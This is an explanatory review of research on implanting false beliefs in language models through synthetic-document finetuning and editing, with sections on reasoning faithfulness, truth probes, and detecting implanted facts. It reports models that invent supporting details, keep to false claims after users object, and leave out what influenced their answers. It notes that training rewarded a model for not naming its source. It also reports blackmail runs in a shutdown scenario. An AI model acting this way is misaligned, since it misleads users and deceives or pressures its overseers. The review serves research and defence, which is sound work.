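Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every set of false claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this with prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains a single model to believe any claim that appears between special tags in its prompt. Each training example is a prompt containing one claim in a single tagged sentence, followed by a document that treats the claim as true. The loss covers only the document.

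The main training set had about 497,000 documents on 1,025 facts. Some documents covered true facts, so that the tags wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. The researchers also added ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers, to keep the trained model's other behaviour the same.

At test time, the tags contain a claim the model has never seen. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate for such claims rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of new claims, but it acted on them without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

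The trained models also embellished the claims. One tagged sentence claimed that the "Wicksell-Haberler Theorem" of 1929 requires central banks to raise interest rates during deflation. When asked to write talking points about it for an interview with a central banker, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B added details that were not in the prompt. It attributed the theorem to the economist Gustav Cassel, cited a "First BIS Handbook of Monetary Policy", and described a rise in American interest rates in 1937 that was supposedly followed by 8.4% growth over two years.

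Some additions explained away contrary evidence. A model based on OLMo-2-7B had the tagged claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. The user pointed out that, according to Apple's own history, the company started in Cupertino in 1976. The model replied that a rebranding in 2006 had caused the confusion, and gave a street address for the original Seattle office.

Sutradhar and Roger picked these transcripts at random from the responses counted as belief, not because they contained inventions. They don't report how often such inventions occur.

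The training probably encourages the model to make up details. The documents contain names, dates and institutions that the tagged sentence doesn't, and some of the instructions to the document generator asked for supporting detail. To predict such a document from one sentence, the model has to supply details it can't find in the prompt. For a new claim, it has seen no documents, so it can only make the details up. CODE trains on responses about a specific article, which should make this less likely, but its two different histories of cricket in the 1790s suggest it can happen there too.

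### When the explanation comes after the answer

The CODE-trained Qwen named ABBA before it mentioned any archives. A language model writes from left to right, so words that follow an answer can't have influenced it. Training on text about the tapes changed the model's weights and may still have influenced the answer, but the written explanation doesn't show whether it did.

Most tests of whether reasoning drives an answer change the written reasoning, so they work only if the reasoning comes before the answer. When the answer comes first, a tester has to change the cause somewhere else. The tester can ask the model to suppose that the tapes are forgeries, or train two copies of the model on different causes.

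### Interfering with the written reasoning

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model can justify an answer without mentioning what influenced it, such as worked examples in the prompt whose correct option is always A.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer changes when they alter its reasoning. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut its reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

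In one algebra problem from the second test, 30% of an imaginary population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6% but chose the option 4.67%.

The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy, so extra computation alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the exact wording didn't carry hidden information. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

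A tester could make similar changes to the reasoning of an edited model that discusses the history of cricket before naming a country.

| Change | Cricket example | What it means if the answer moves |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Ask for the answer before the documents come up | The model needed the rest of its reasoning |
| Insert an error | Write that the documents describe a game in New Zealand | The model follows its own text, perhaps only by copying the country |
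| Change the cause | Add that the documents have turned out to be forgeries | The answer depends on the evidence |
| Reword a sentence | Write "papers" instead of "documents" | The model reacts to harmless changes, so its other results mean little |

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses a harmless rewording as a placebo, alongside a change to an intermediate value whose correct consequence a program can calculate. It also scores every response, including those where the model's original answer was wrong. A test limited to successful edits would leave out the facts the model holds least firmly, and it may rely on its reasoning most for those facts.

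When changing a model's reasoning doesn't change its answer, it can be hard to tell whether the model used that reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B and sorted the results by whether the model continued as if the error weren't there, noticed and corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. A model that corrects the error has taken its reasoning into account, even though its answer stays the same.

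The errors led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's accuracy before any interference was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively. Within MMLU, the rate of wrong answers caused by the errors ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a subject called global facts. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) similarly found that answers to knowledge questions depended more on the written reasoning in languages with fewer resources.

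If models rely on their reasoning mainly when they can't answer reliably without it, a successful edit could make its own explanation unnecessary. The more strongly a model is trained to output "cricket comes from Australia", the less it needs the colonial documents to produce that answer. It would still cite the documents when asked why, but they would no longer affect the answer.

### Reasoning models

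*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models do. But Jia and Mu cite research from the same year in which such models acknowledged less than 20% of the time that they had relied on a hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8% with one grading method and 94.8% with another, so differences in grading may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

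For an edited model, the training text plays the role of the hint. A complete account of why the model answers "Australia" would include that someone trained it on an invented article. None of the CODE responses that Li and colleagues print mention this, and the model may have no access to that information.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for when DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) settle on an answer. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations, or made the model answer immediately. A second language model read the reasoning up to the same point and judged whether that text had indicated an answer yet.

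On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the answer could often be read from the model's activations near the start, long before it was clear from the text. On difficult graduate-level science questions, the activations and the text progressed towards the answer at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the science questions, where 0 means equal rates. Some of the long reasoning was still genuine. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence had also shifted a great deal.

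*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also found that steps written after a model has committed to an answer have little effect on that answer. "Where was cricket created?" is a recall question, so an edited model may well commit to "Australia" before it writes anything about documents.

Editing the text of a model's reasoning may also make the model look more dependent on that reasoning than it is. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, had Qwen3-4B follow chains of made-up facts and write down the result of each step. When they replaced a result in the text, 88.2% of the final answers changed as predicted. When they instead left the text alone and swapped in the activations from a run in which that step had a different result, only 76.9% of the answers changed.

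Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that scores from text editing should be treated as upper bounds. However, swapping activations may understate the effect. Even when they swapped the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt, on which the whole step depends, only 83% of the answers changed.

### What truth probes can and can't detect

Because behaviour can mislead, researchers also look for signs of belief in a model's activations. A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates whether the model represents a statement as true:

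p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the vector of activations at the end of the statement. The weights w and the constant b come from training the probe on statements known to be true or false.

Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on 200 general-knowledge questions and then applied them to implanted claims. A claim passed only if the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false. Most claims implanted by SDF passed, except the egregious ones. Claims that the model had only read in a system prompt also did well, even though the model often gave them up under pressure. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that a model holds a claim firmly.

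In a stricter test, adversarial probing, the researchers searched for any single direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one Llama 3.1 8B model and used 20 more topics that they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. They included the true implanted facts so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by recognising synthetic training material.

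The adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. A linear probe could not distinguish these claims from genuine knowledge.

An adversarial probe may pick out a claim even when the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal a text seemed. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have responded to style. CODE's narratives could affect a probe in a similar way, since the ABBA article describes a "landmark discovery" that rewrites rock history.

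Probes can also miss disbelief that doesn't lie along a single direction. And a probe applied to "ABBA performed *The Unforgettable Fire*" doesn't show how the model represents the cause given for that claim. A tester could check this by also applying the probe to a statement of the cause, such as "Carl Magnus Palm found ABBA's original tapes".

### Counting falsity words with the Jacobian lens

Sutradhar and Roger used a different method, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words. A fitted matrix J converts the activation vector h of a given layer into the form that vectors have in the final layer. The model's own output matrix U then turns the result into a score for each word:

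word scores = U · norm(J · h)

The norm function is the rescaling the model applies before its output. At each position, the researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words were on a list of English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The table gives the averages over the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, measured just after the model read a tagged claim.

| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words among the top ten |
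|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | False claims implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

By this measure, the prompt-conditioned model treats a false claim in the tags almost exactly like a true one. The result was the same when Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, so an outdated lens can't explain it.

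But the word list covers only some of the ways a model might not believe a claim. It includes "false" and "bogus" but not "fictional", "hypothetical" or "supposedly". A model that treats the tagged text as a role to play could therefore score near zero. The adversarial probe that responded to hypothetical scenarios suggests this gap matters.

Training may also have suppressed the models' warnings about false claims without changing what the models believe. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without tags, the original model scored 1.74 and the trained models scored only 0.31 to 0.34, so training had evidently made them less likely to flag false statements in that position. A low score inside the tags might therefore mean that the model believes the claim, or that it has learned not to assess text there.

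If the count measured belief well, it would predict which claims a model gives up when a user objects. In the prompt-conditioned model, the count had almost no correlation with whether the model kept a claim (0.03). After further training with reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to keep claims with a higher count (a correlation of −0.37).

### Rewarding a model for not naming its source

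The prompt-conditioned model often cited its prompt, and the further training rewarded it for acting on a false claim without doing so.

The model was correct when it named the prompt as the source of the claim. If it stops doing so, it may have come to treat the claim as its own knowledge, or it may only have learned to leave out the source. Both earn the same reward. Even before this stage, one model wrote "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates", although the claim came from its prompt. Rewarding such responses could train a model to misstate its sources, which is a form of confabulation.

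Two failed runs show how easily a model can score well without genuine belief. In an early version, 17% of the responses that earned the reward didn't show genuine belief. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the model almost stopped reasoning and reached a belief rate of 100%.

Sutradhar and Roger tested the final model on different kinds of questions from those in its training, which helps. They also kept the Jacobian lens out of the reward, so training didn't directly reward the model for using fewer falsity words. But most of their behavioural tests still counted citing the prompt as a failure, and the model had practised avoiding that in training.

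### How serious are the risks?

Li and colleagues warn that someone could use CODE to make a model spread convincing misinformation, and they recommend checking facts before editing them in. Anyone can already ask a language model to write a fake news article, but an edited model is more worrying because it gives the false answer even to a sincere question, with no suspicious prompt to inspect. However, an attacker would have to persuade people to use the edited model. Neither Li and colleagues nor Sutradhar and Roger tested whether readers believe the responses.

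A model can also keep affirming a false fact after a user objects. When its prompt gave a false founding date and place for Netflix, the prompt-conditioned model twice affirmed that they were accurate after the user objected, and wrote that "there is no contradiction with authoritative references". Across 80 false claims, the prompt-conditioned model still affirmed the claim after two objections in 47% of conversations, or 55% after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

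A model that has learned a true update should keep to it when a user merely insists on the old answer. The user in these conversations appealed to reliable sources but never produced one, so the test measured how the model resists insistence more than how it resists evidence. A better test would compare the model's responses to a vague objection and to a specific one, such as an objection that links to the company's registration documents.

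CODE may also remove a useful warning. If a model generates the claim that cricket is Australian, followed by an argument for England, the output is confusing, but the reader can see that something is wrong. After CODE, the reader gets a confident answer with a reason. This is an improvement when the update is true, but when it is false, the reader loses the clearest sign of the error, and a coherent explanation may persuade people who would have checked a bare assertion.

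Training on invented material can also affect what a model takes to be real. To test this, Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were "real or fictional" and compared the probabilities of the two words:

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They averaged p(e) over 24 real things, such as olivine, and subtracted the average over 24 made-up things of the same types, such as the mineral "orrenite". A perfect score is 1.

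| Model | Average for real things | Average for made-up things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary SDF | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models became more likely to accept invented things as real, but they didn't start to doubt real ones. The ordinary SDF figures are averages over 25 models, each trained on a single false claim, so even one claim can have a broad effect. The models were still much better at recognising well-known fiction such as Hogwarts, and after ordinary SDF they gave such things an average of only 0.063.

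Prompt-conditioned SDF may have done better because its training data also included true facts and ordinary instructions, which could have preserved the model's judgement even without the tags. Nobody appears to have given this test to a CODE-trained model. CODE uses far less text about each claim, but that text can include invented institutions, such as the football museum in the "halfback" article.

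### Research uses and authentic documents

Researchers have good reasons to implant false beliefs despite these risks, since some safety tests only work if the model is wrong about its situation. Prompt-conditioned SDF could make such tests much less work, because a tester could change the belief by changing a sentence in the prompt.

The first attempts to use it this way were disappointing. Sutradhar and Roger put Qwen3.6-27B in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. A tagged claim that the situation was real didn't clearly change the model's behaviour. The trained model used blackmail in 8 of 120 runs with the claim in the tags, 13 with the same text elsewhere in the system prompt, and 13 with no such claim. Even without the claim, it rarely wrote that it was in a test, so the claim could do little to reduce its suspicion.

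People who only want to keep a model up to date don't need invented evidence. If they train it on real news reports, as Li and colleagues suggest, a reader can check the reason the model gives. The model could still add details of its own, or give a true reason that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Real reports can also be wrong about causes, especially when they rely on a politician's own explanation for resigning.

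### Finding an implanted fact

Narrow fine-tuning, meaning training on a single subject, often leaves a trace that others can find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

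difference at position j = average over texts of (h fine-tuned − h original)

The activation differences were related to the training even though the texts were not. When the researchers translated these differences into words for a model trained on the false baking advice, the results included "Culinary". Adding the differences to the model's activations while it wrote also made it produce text resembling its training documents.

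The researchers then gave these clues to an AI agent, which could also send up to five prompts to both models, and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. It identified at least the general subject for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had false facts implanted by SDF. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the clues identified the details less often, receiving one of the top two grades for 30% of the models.

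This kind of detection is easy to weaken. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary web text into the training data greatly reduced the traces. When web text made up half the data, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded the grade for identifying the general subject. Slocum and colleagues already use such a mixture. In some models, the extra text also weakened the implanted false belief.

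The method also requires the weights of both models. A company that hosts openly available models could run it on new uploads, but someone who uses a model through a website could not. The method hasn't been tried on CODE, which trains on short responses about a few facts instead of thousands of documents on one subject. A simpler way to check a suspicious answer is to ask the original model the same question. If the two models give different answers about who recorded *The Unforgettable Fire*, the reader at least knows which claim to look up.
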